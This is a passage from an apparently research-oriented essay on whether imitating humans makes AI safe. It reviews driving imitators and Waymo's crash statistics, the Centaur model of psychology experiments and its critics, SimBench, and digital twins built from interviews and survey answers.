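Reinforcement learning alone produced a car that swerved, accelerated abruptly and made slow progress. Adding human data made its driving more normal. The reward was most useful where there were few human examples to copy. Adding it to cloning more than halved the failures in the hardest segments, but across all segments MGAIL did about as well as the combined method and made more progress.

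The choice of recordings also mattered. The plain clone failed in 9.7% of the hardest segments when Lu and colleagues trained it on all the data, but in 5.8% when they trained it on only the hardest tenth. Most of the full dataset was ordinary driving, from which the clone learned little about danger.

These failure rates exaggerate the danger, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined method, another vehicle hit the model's car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. Many failures were also too minor for a police report. But the clone failed in about one ten-second segment in 27, while people drive about 3.6 million such segments per police-reported crash. Even if only one failure in a thousand were serious enough to report, the clone would have reportable crashes more than a hundred times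 as often as people do.

A small steering error is harmless on an empty street but causes a crash next to a parked car. An imitator's errors can therefore look like quirks in nearly every recording and still make it dangerous. At least at these amounts of data, driving is a counterexample to Cohen's expectation that an inaccurate imitator would err mostly on harmless quirks.

### Half a million hours

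Waymo later tested whether much more data and compute would help. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of manual driving by the company's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. That was about 300 times as many hours as ChauffeurNet used. At the national rates above, drivers would have about five injury crashes over that distance and roughly a one in eleven chance of a fatal one.

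The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model took five seconds of traffic as input and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The largest runs used on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP, somewhat less than the chess imitator Allie used. Loss fell as a power law of compute. The best way to use ten times as much compute was to train a model 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as much data.

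For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of data to cover the less common maneuvers.

The loss curve also bent as compute rose, and a power law with an added constant fit it much better than a pure power law. The constant could be the irreducible loss, or it could come from the limited dataset, overlap between training examples, or details that the models never received. Until someone separates these causes, nobody can subtract the constant from the loss to find the KL divergence between the model and human drivers.

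To test whether lower loss meant better driving, the researchers briefly trained the models to follow a route, then let them control a car in 30-second simulations. The number of failures fell as training compute rose, following a similar curve to the loss. Lower loss is a more reliable sign of better driving when the training method stays the same. These models differed mainly in scale, whereas ChauffeurNet's versions were trained in different ways, which may explain why its better driver had worse predictions.

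A run failed if the car caused a collision or if it covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. A car that was safer than the human because it drove much more slowly would therefore fail. The falling curve shows that larger models drove more like people by this measure, but not how much of the improvement was in safety.

Ten times a second, the cars' system also generated 128 possible plans and chose one close to the average, with a small preference for progress, rather than sampling actions directly from the imitator. This filters out unusual plans, which probably makes the driving safer and less varied than the behavior the model learned.

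In another experiment, the researchers left out the safety drivers' own paths and trained only on those of other road users observed by the cars. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two or three miles driven by the safety drivers. Observed data is cheap to collect because a test car passes many other vehicles, but the model then learns from whoever happened to be on the road, including people who were speeding or drunk.

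### Scoring simulated drivers for realism

Developers of driverless cars also need simulated people to test the cars against. In 2023, Waymo started a public competition for such simulations. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali et al., 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior, which makes the competition one of the few large ones to reward fidelity instead of skill.

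Each entry receives one second of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times (*UniMM*, 2025). In the scoring described in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the organizers estimate how probable the recorded human behavior was, given the 32 simulations, for each of nine features of the traffic. If a recorded car was going 22 miles an hour and most of the simulated versions were going about the same speed, the speed score is high. Four features concern speed and acceleration, three distance from others and collisions, and two the edge of the road. The overall score is an average from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to collisions.

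As with move matching in chess, even a perfect imitator would score below the maximum, because human drivers vary.

According to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the competition's training data consists of 486,995 scenarios of 9.1 seconds each. That is about 51 days of traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an imitator trained on 52 days of human data with simulated drivers that learned mainly through self-play, which means driving among copies of themselves. The imitator scored 0.755, self-play alone scored 0.68, and self-play with a small amount of human data scored 0.725. Increasing the amount of human data in this last method barely changed its score.

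Hand-written rules do surprisingly well. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator that doesn't learn from recordings, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge. If the two sets of scores are comparable, using 52 days of human data raised the score by about 0.10 over fixed rules, and self-play with a little human data achieved about 70% of that gain.

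The imitator had the highest realism score, but it collided more often and completed its routes less often than the self-play drivers. Its driving was more like people's on average but less like theirs in avoiding collisions, which matters most for safety. The self-play drivers had practiced avoiding collisions, while the imitator had mostly seen people who never came close to colliding.

The score can't measure collisions finely enough to correct this. At the national rate, a car drives the equivalent of about 4.5 million eight-second clips between police-reported crashes. A simulated driver that crashed a thousand times as often would still average only one crash every 4,500 clips, so its score would be almost the same as a safe driver's. The competition measures how realistic ordinary driving is, which is useful for testing other cars but of very little use for judging rare crashes.

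### How many miles a safety claim needs

Testers can instead ignore resemblance and count crashes. Let λ be the human rate of fatal crashes per mile. If a fleet has exactly that rate, its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

e^(−λn).

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no higher than λ, the testers need this chance to be at most 5%:

n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / (1.69 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 177 million miles.

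At the table's rate for vehicles in fatal crashes, one hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need nearly seven years to complete the test. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and the same formula then gives 275 million miles. At the table's rate, the requirement rises to 281 million miles after one fatal crash during the test and 373 million after two.

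A perfect copy of the average driver would fail this test 95% of the time by having a fatal crash before the end. A fleet five times safer than people would pass only 55% of the time. Proving that an imitator is no worse than its demonstrators therefore requires either an imitator much safer than they are or a far longer test. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's RAND study of the problem, concludes that developers may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. It argues that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale.

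One response is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In a system safety mailing list thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher proposed asking how much crash-free driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that their car has a tenth of the human fatal-crash rate, and think that otherwise it has the human rate. About 49 million miles without a fatal crash would raise their confidence to 95%. That is much less driving, but the result depends on the initial 90% confidence. For an imitator, that confidence would have to come from evidence about how it behaves in rare situations, and neither a low average loss nor a high realism score provides that evidence.

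### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company publishes its crash rates next to estimates for people driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
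| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human injury rate here is four times the national rate in the earlier table. Waymo's taxis drive mainly in dense parts of cities, where people crash more, so the company adjusts the human rate to match. It also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The results include every crash in which the Waymo car was hit, regardless of who was at fault.

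Researchers outside Waymo have found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 driverless crashes serious enough that police would normally record them. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate.

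Waymo has driven 271 million miles, more than the 177 million in the example, but this doesn't establish whether its fatal-crash rate is below the human one. The example assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately from those with serious injuries. The national rate is also the wrong comparison for city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its figures combine many versions of the software, so they describe the fleet's history better than the current version.

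### Safer than people, but not a copy of them

Waymo's researchers train models on human driving, and this training may contribute a good deal to how the deployed cars drive. But the company doesn't aim to copy human drivers faithfully. It designed the cars to obey the speed limit, and they can't drink or look at a phone. NHTSA attributes 30% of US traffic deaths in 2024 to crashes with a drunk driver and 29% to crashes involving speeding, with some deaths in both groups. A faithful imitator of the average driver would reproduce the behavior that leads to these deaths.

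Carlsmith argued that a system could be safe without resembling a person, and this record is good evidence that he is right about driving. The competition's results also support him, because the most realistic simulated driver collided more often than less realistic ones. Developers made more progress on safety by pursuing it directly than by pursuing fidelity to human driving.

This conclusion is somewhat weakened by the human benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Someone building a safe imitator would copy a careful driver, and that copy might also be much safer than average. Waymo says it would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. Preventing every death linked to alcohol or speeding would cut the national total by at most 59%, while Waymo's reduction in serious crashes is 95%. The two figures cover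 different roads and different outcomes, but they suggest that good behavior doesn't explain all of Waymo's advantage.

The crash record also doesn't show how unusual Waymo's driving is. In ordinary traffic, its cars may behave much as a cautious person would, and some of their safety may depend on this, because other drivers need to predict what they will do. In one of the tests by Lu and colleagues, the car trained only by reinforcement learning slowed down in an intersection and was hit from behind. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected of human drivers, while at intersections it had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected. Drivers who follow a Waymo may sometimes misjudge it, although rear-end crashes also depend on how closely people follow and how attentive they are.

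Waymo's safety record covers a narrower range of conditions than people drive in. The published comparison includes only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In confusing situations, a car can request help from a remote worker, much as the cautious imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda queries its demonstrator. The record therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars, the maps and the remote workers.

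Driving also suits this approach unusually well, because developers can define a collision, penalize it in simulation and count it on the road, and they can tolerate some failures while they count. Waymo's record includes about 180 injury crashes, enough to show a clear difference from human drivers. Developers could not measure the rate of a much worse kind of harm this way, because it would be unacceptable to let it happen 180 times.

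## Centaur and the prediction of choices in psychology experiments

Chess and driving are single skills, but an imitator of a whole person would need to cover far more. Psychologists have spent decades recording how people gamble, memorize, categorize and learn in controlled experiments, where many people face the same choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) combined 160 of these experiments into one dataset, Psych-101, and trained a single model, Centaur, on all of it. They hoped Centaur would be a step toward a unified theory of the mind. It is also a behavioral clone of tens of thousands of people, and they scored it by cross-entropy, which measures fidelity to human choices instead of skill at the tasks.

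### A small addition to a large model

Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 each. The researchers rewrote every session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and each response in order. In most experiments, participants respond by pressing a button. Typically, they press one of two keys to play one of two slot machines, see the payout and play again. According to the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), one common task takes about 20 minutes. If every participant's session took that long, the dataset would represent 20,000 hours, or ten working years. At $20 an hour, the rate used earlier for Minecraft players, that would cost $400,000.

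Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had already trained on text. The researchers left these parameters unchanged and added small trainable parts called adapters. A language model repeatedly multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, and each adapter adds a correction to one of these tables. A table with 8,192 rows and columns holds 67 million numbers. Its correction is built from two strips, each eight numbers wide, which together hold 131,000. In total, the adapters have about 100 million parameters, or 0.15% of Llama's number. Training adjusted them to make the participants' responses more probable and did not score predictions of the other text.

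Training Centaur took about five days on one A100 chip, which can do at most 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. That is less than a quarter of what the chess imitator Allie needed. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training Centaur added about 1/50,000 to the compute already used. The amount of data limited training before compute did, because more than one pass over the data led to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones.

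Fine-tuning Centaur took little compute because its base model had already been trained with a lot of it. Minitaur, a version built on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, predicted people well in experiments like those in its training data but was less reliable in unfamiliar ones.

### How well Centaur predicts people

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with plain Llama and with cognitive models, the small formulas that psychologists build by hand for particular tasks. For the slot machines, the standard formula keeps an estimated value V for each machine. After a payout r, it updates the value of the machine just played:

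V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how far one payout moves a machine's estimated value, and the model usually picks the machine with the higher estimate. The table shows the average loss in nats per response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
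| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. For the second test, the researchers changed a task in which participants choose spaceships to search planets for treasure, replacing the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 contains no experiments with exactly three slot machines and none on logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama in six other kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although in one of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

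The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. Psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but here each model had to use one set of parameters for everyone. Even so, the cognitive model beat Centaur in one experiment according to the published paper, and in two according to the preprint. One of the two was the horizon task, a slot-machine game, in which the cognitive model's loss was 0.360 and Centaur's was 0.403. The irreducible loss can't be above the cognitive model's, so Centaur's KL divergence from people in that task must be at least about 0.044 nats per choice. An ideal judge would need at most 40 choices to recognize Centaur. By the same reasoning, the judge would need at most 13 choices on average to recognize plain Llama across the familiar experiments.

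Performing most of these tasks at a human level takes almost no data or compute. A formula with a few parameters can play slot machines about as well as people do, and a few lines of code can remember a list of any length. Nearly all the additional effort that went into Centaur served to make its behavior resemble that of people.

### How much of a choice is predictable

A loss of 0.44 nats could be excellent or poor, depending on how unpredictable people are. If researchers can estimate the noise ceiling, they can calculate a model's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the model achieves:

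completeness = (guessing loss − model loss) / (guessing loss − best possible loss).

Suppose that 70% of people take the first of two gambles. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.6931 nats. A predictor that knows only the gambles does best by predicting 70%, which gives a loss of 0.6109. A model that predicts 60% has a loss of 0.6325, so its completeness is (0.6931 − 0.6325) / (0.6931 − 0.6109), or 74%.

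Now suppose that the average combines two groups of people. Half take the first gamble 90% of the time, and the other half take it 50% of the time. Given enough of someone's earlier choices, a model can infer which group the person belongs to, and its average loss falls to 0.5091. By the same formula, its completeness is 224%. This can exceed 100% because the ceiling applies only to predictors that ignore the person's history.

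In a large set of choices between gambles, Centaur's loss was 0.427, compared with 0.656 for a cognitive model, and it performed well above the estimated ceiling for predictions from the question alone. When it had to predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones, it did only about as well as the cognitive model and reached roughly half of that ceiling. The same pattern appeared in an experiment on choosing between small rewards now and larger ones later. In both tasks, then, Centaur's advantage came from reading the person's previous answers.

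Nobody has a good estimate of how well any model could predict the choices in most of Psych-101. In an experiment where each choice depends on earlier payouts, participants soon have different histories, and few ever face the same situation. Chess researchers have the same problem with positions that occur only once.

### Acting without a person to follow

In all of these tests, Centaur predicted one response at a time, given the person's real earlier responses. A model that is used to imitate someone has only its own earlier responses to build on, so the researchers also ran Centaur through three experiments in which its own choices were fed back to it.

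In the horizon task, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar machines about as much as they did. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever worked last time, and others do a mixture. Centaur's runs showed a similar spread. In the third experiment, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player. Like people, Centaur was better at predicting humans. It was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% of the time about the artificial player.

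Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran similar tests, and Centaur did much worse. In one test, it chose between two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, with the odds swapped after 50 turns. People notice such a swap within several turns, but Centaur adapted weakly. In some runs it kept playing the machine that now paid out less often, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. Llama predicted the recorded choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted in a more human way when generating its own choices.

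A simple imitator shows how this can happen. Suppose a person plays the first machine for 54 turns and the second for the remaining 46. An imitator that repeats the last choice with a probability of 98/99 has an average loss of about 0.06 nats per turn, far below the 0.69 of guessing. It predicts every choice well except the switch, and that one choice hardly affects the average, even though it showed that the person was paying attention. But when the imitator runs by itself, it switches at random, whatever the machines pay, and has only a 10% chance of switching in the ten turns after the swap.

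In principle, one-step prediction with no error at any step is enough to produce human sessions, because the human-first divergence over a whole session is the sum of the divergences at each step. But an imitator with a low average loss can still make errors at the few steps that matter, and distribution shift can then make those errors worse.

The critics' tests have weaknesses too. For the swapped machines, the critics compared Centaur with choices generated by the learning formula above, not with people's choices. They did use human data for the horizon task, and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. This conflicts with the original result, but the two teams used different measures. Binz and colleagues compared total points and a fitted measure of exploration, while the critics looked at how often each choice was the best one. Centaur did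 worst on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. It kept applying a rule after the rule had changed, and abandoned correct rules, much more often than people do.

### Whether Centaur follows the instructions

Much of Centaur's accuracy comes from patterns in the participants' earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without the task in its input, but that without the earlier choices it did worse than those models on some tasks.

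Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best, after deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with an order always to answer J. With the instructions deleted or replaced, Centaur still predicted the recorded choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it did so on two. It was most accurate with the full text, so it did make some use of the task information.

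The result with the false order is weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds. The people in the recordings had never seen that order, and in the transcripts they pressed other keys. A reader who sees a participant ignore an instruction twenty times should expect the participant to ignore it again. A better test would give the order at the start of a new session, let Centaur respond freely, and compare its responses with those of people given the same order.

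An imitator should use a person's history, because habits are part of how people behave. But this risks causal confusion, which researchers also had to guard against in driving and video games. For example, a model imitating a clerk who has approved a hundred invoices may approve the next one even after the manager has written to say stop.

### Superhuman memory and the missing theory

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur outside ordinary experiments. His team found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, *Science*, 2025).

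Centaur predicted participants' responses in Psych-101's digit memory test much better than a cognitive model did. But a language model can look back at any digit in its input, and the dataset presumably includes no one trying to recall 256 digits, so Centaur had no examples of people failing at that length. A person imitating Yudkowsky's pocket calculator has too little ability, whereas an imitator more capable than its demonstrators has to learn every human limitation from examples. Without those examples, it may perform better than a person would. Cohen's plan relies on some human limitations, since he expects imitators to plan as lazily as people do.

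Other objections concern what Centaur explains. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that predicting behavior isn't the same as explaining it, and that even a model that behaved like a person under every manipulation might teach psychologists little. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) points out that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments. It continues a story about a participant and never takes part in the experiment itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the inference that because a model behaves like people, it uses the same mechanisms.

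These are good objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but an imitator doesn't have to be one. A system writing a story about a careful employee would be a faithful imitator if it always continued the story as that employee would have acted. The results on free-running behavior, memory and instructions do count against Centaur as an imitator, because they show it acting unlike people. Explanation matters to safety less directly, because someone who understood why an imitator matched its demonstrator would have better grounds for expecting the match to continue in new situations.

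Binz and colleagues have said little in direct reply. They had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's work when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, which also quoted an outside researcher, Chris Burr, as saying that tests on four tasks don't refute the whole approach. Binz and colleagues' original paper already addresses part of the criticism by reporting how much accuracy Centaur loses without the earlier choices. In 2026 they reported that, on a much larger dataset, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, even in tasks it hadn't trained on. This is a fair answer to the charge that Centaur had only memorized its training experiments, but not to the results on free-running behavior, because Centaur was again predicting one response at a time.

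### What scale and post-training do to fidelity

The larger dataset is Psych-201, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101. The researchers used it to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions post-trained to follow instructions, reason or process images.

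Newer base models predicted people better than older ones. Post-training made nearly every model worse, and the loss has grown in newer models. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss from instruction training rose from a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but Centaur's gain on unfamiliar tasks was only 0.28. The largest losses were in language and reasoning experiments, where people rely on rules of thumb and developers train models to give correct answers. Post-trained models also give more predictable answers than people do, but this didn't explain the whole loss, because their most probable answer matched people's less often than the base models' did.

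Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, studied groups instead of individuals. They combined 20 datasets of opinions, judgments and choices from people in more than 130 countries, and asked 45 language models what share of a group would give each answer. With P for the real shares, Q for the model's and U for equal shares, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. In the example with the gambles, 70% of people take the first and the model predicts 60%. The distance from people's choices is 0.1 for the model and 0.2 for an even split, so the model scores 50. The actual benchmark divides by an average over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly. The score is much like completeness, except that it measures distance in shares instead of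 nats.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than assigning an equal share to every answer. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters doubled. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model scored 23.8 with 32 billion parameters and 27.6 with 72 billion, or about 3.3 points per doubling. At that rate, a score of 100 would take 22 more doublings, which would make the model about 4 million times as large. Two models are a poor basis for a forecast, and better training methods could change it, but the estimate suggests that improving fidelity through size alone would require impractically large models.

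Letting models reason for longer didn't improve their scores, and it slightly lowered Claude's. Scores correlated strongly with broad knowledge but only weakly with skill in advanced mathematics. Developers have recently put much of their effort into reasoning, so reaching human-level ability and imitating people faithfully may require different kinds of work.

SimBench's best models are all post-trained, which appears to contradict Psych-201, but its detailed results are more consistent with Psych-201. Instruction training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree and lowered them on questions where people's answers are very mixed. Hu and colleagues explain this with the two directions of KL divergence. Pretraining minimizes KL(human‖model), so the model covers the full range of human answers. Post-training usually rewards the answer raters like best, so the model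 concentrates on that answer.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. In SimBench, a post-trained model states what percentage of people would choose each answer, whereas Psych-201 uses the model's own probability of giving each answer. The second measure is the relevant one for imitation, because a model can correctly state that 30% of people would refuse an offer and still accept it every time.

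Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than its base model but well below the 16.6 scored by the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions. Training on ten million choices in laboratory tasks evidently improved its predictions of how people answer surveys only a little.

A newer model, Chiron, uses broader data. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested it on 288,307 records of people and 1.41 million decisions, from questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. It predicted individuals' answers with an average accuracy of 50%, compared with 39 to 42% for leading language models. In simulations of 15 experiments outside its training data, it got the direction of the effect right 90.5% of the time. Other models badly exaggerated effect sizes because their simulated participants were too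 alike, and Chiron's error was at least 82% smaller.

But most of Chiron's data is self-reported. The researchers also rarely had individual responses from the social science experiments, so they invented participants whose answers matched the published averages and spreads. Many different populations could fit those figures. A model trained this way may reproduce an average faithfully but mispredict unusual people, who cause most disasters.

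### Restraint, honesty and power

Psych-101 was designed to cover learning and decision-making, and few of its experiments give anyone a chance to do harm. Some do involve restraint. In one, participants must avoid pressing a key when a certain signal appears. Centaur's average loss there, its best in any experiment, rounds to zero, meaning that it was below 0.00005 nats per response. Even so, by the human-first bound on rare events, an act that the participants never performed could make up one in 20,000 of Centaur's responses. In another experiment, people choose between money now and more money later, and taking the money now hurts nobody. Centaur predicted these choices far better than a cognitive model did, with a loss of 0.434 against 0.659.

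Economic games come closer, because one player's choice usually affects what another player earns. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models on the records of 6,279 people who played such games. Psychologists also run experiments in which participants can cheat for small sums, for example by misreporting a die roll. An imitator trained on data from many such experiments could learn how often people lie for a few dollars when they think no one can check.

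The larger benchmarks test moral choices and dishonesty mainly with hypothetical cases and questionnaires. Models in SimBench predicted people's stated opinions well but were weaker on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. On a questionnaire that measures willingness to manipulate others, they often did worse than a baseline that assumes people choose each answer equally often. Hu and colleagues link this last result to training that discourages models from expressing such views. A post-trained imitator may therefore describe people as more scrupulous than they admit to being. Chiron's data includes the same kind of questionnaire and a survey question on whether cheating on taxes is justifiable. Dishonest people have a reason to answer these questions as honest people would, so the answers show what people are willing to say and may not reflect how they act.

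Power is harder still to study in a laboratory. A researcher can put a participant in charge of dividing a small sum, but can't give them control of a company or an army. Participants also know that someone is recording them and that the session will soon end. Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on how people would behave outside those conditions.

Researchers could at least measure how well an imitator extrapolates to higher stakes. They could train it on experiments where cheating pays a few cents, then have it predict how often people cheat when cheating pays a hundred times as much. An imitator that failed this test would be unreliable at predicting how its demonstrator would respond to a large bribe.

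## Models of individual people built from interviews and logs

Centaur learned from the pooled choices of 60,000 people, so it imitates a typical participant unless it sees someone's earlier choices. Making a machine as trustworthy as a particular person requires a model of that person, including how they differ from the average. Researchers have tried to build such models, often called digital twins, from interviews, questionnaires and records of phone use. A general language model can fill in a questionnaire without knowing anything about the person it stands for, so the personal data serves only to make its answers match that person's.

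### A thousand people and two hours each

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhood, family, work and political views. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The participants themselves answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later because people don't always answer the same way twice.

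The study's main score, called the normalized score, divides the model's accuracy in matching a person's answers by how consistently that person repeats them when asked again. The model matched 69% of the original answers and people repeated 81% of theirs, so the normalized score was about 85%. A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%.

A 2026 revision shows how little it takes to score in the seventies. It uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table's last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's consistency with their own answers.

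| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic information | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic information thus barely improved predictions on these questions, while the interview closed half the gap. However, a person's consistency isn't quite a noise ceiling. Someone who gives their usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a model that always gives the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A model can therefore score above 100% relative to the person's consistency without varying its answers as the person does.

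Additional interview time helped less and less. With a random fifth of the transcript, equal to 24 minutes of interview, the model matched 67.1% of answers, 6.7 points better than with demographics alone. The other 96 minutes added only 2.3 points. If the gap to people's own consistency kept shrinking at that rate, halving the remaining gap would take about 460 hours of interviews per person, though this figure is very rough because it rests on two measurements. Using a newer model also helped little, as GPT-4o had already matched 69% of answers in 2024, so the main limit seems to be what the transcripts contain.

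Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, but Park and colleagues designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Why other digital twins look much worse

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins. For $37 each, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. This took each person about 2.4 hours, including answering 88 of the questions again about two weeks later. The twins, language models given a person's other answers, predicted the 88 answers with an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. The ratio of the two, the normalized score, is 88%, similar to the score from the interviews.

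The accuracy measure in this study gives partial credit for near misses. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 5/6. Random answers therefore score 59.2%. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random answers and human consistency.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins could now use all 500 of a person's earlier answers, but this hardly helped.

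| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from predicting what people in general would say. The difference in accuracy between twins built from 500 answers and twins built from 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results, and twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

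Peng and colleagues' results conflict with the interview study partly because the two studies used different measures. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. They point out that the earlier study instead computed each person's correlation across questions. Suppose that a third of the questions in a survey have an average answer of 6, a third have 4 and a third have 2, and that people typically differ from these averages by about one point. A model that gives everyone the average answers can't predict how one person differs from another, but it will still have a correlation of about 0.85 with each person across questions.

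The normalized score adds to the confusion because a model given no information about the person already scores 75%. But the raw results also differ. The interview improved accuracy by nine points over demographics, while the 500 answers barely improved it. The most likely reason is how closely the questions matched the data. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. A personality questionnaire is much less useful for predicting what someone thinks of a hiring algorithm.

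A twin can therefore be quite accurate on topics close to those the person has discussed and still default to average answers elsewhere. The 2026 simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a generic simulation on 64%. In the 19 new studies, the twins' answers were instead closer to those of a generic model than to those of the people they represented.

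### Predicting what someone does next

People's answers to questions cover only a little of what they do. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, covering 28 days and 1,837 hours of use. A language model that can read images turned the screenshots into 359,219 short descriptions of actions, about one for every 18 seconds of screen time.

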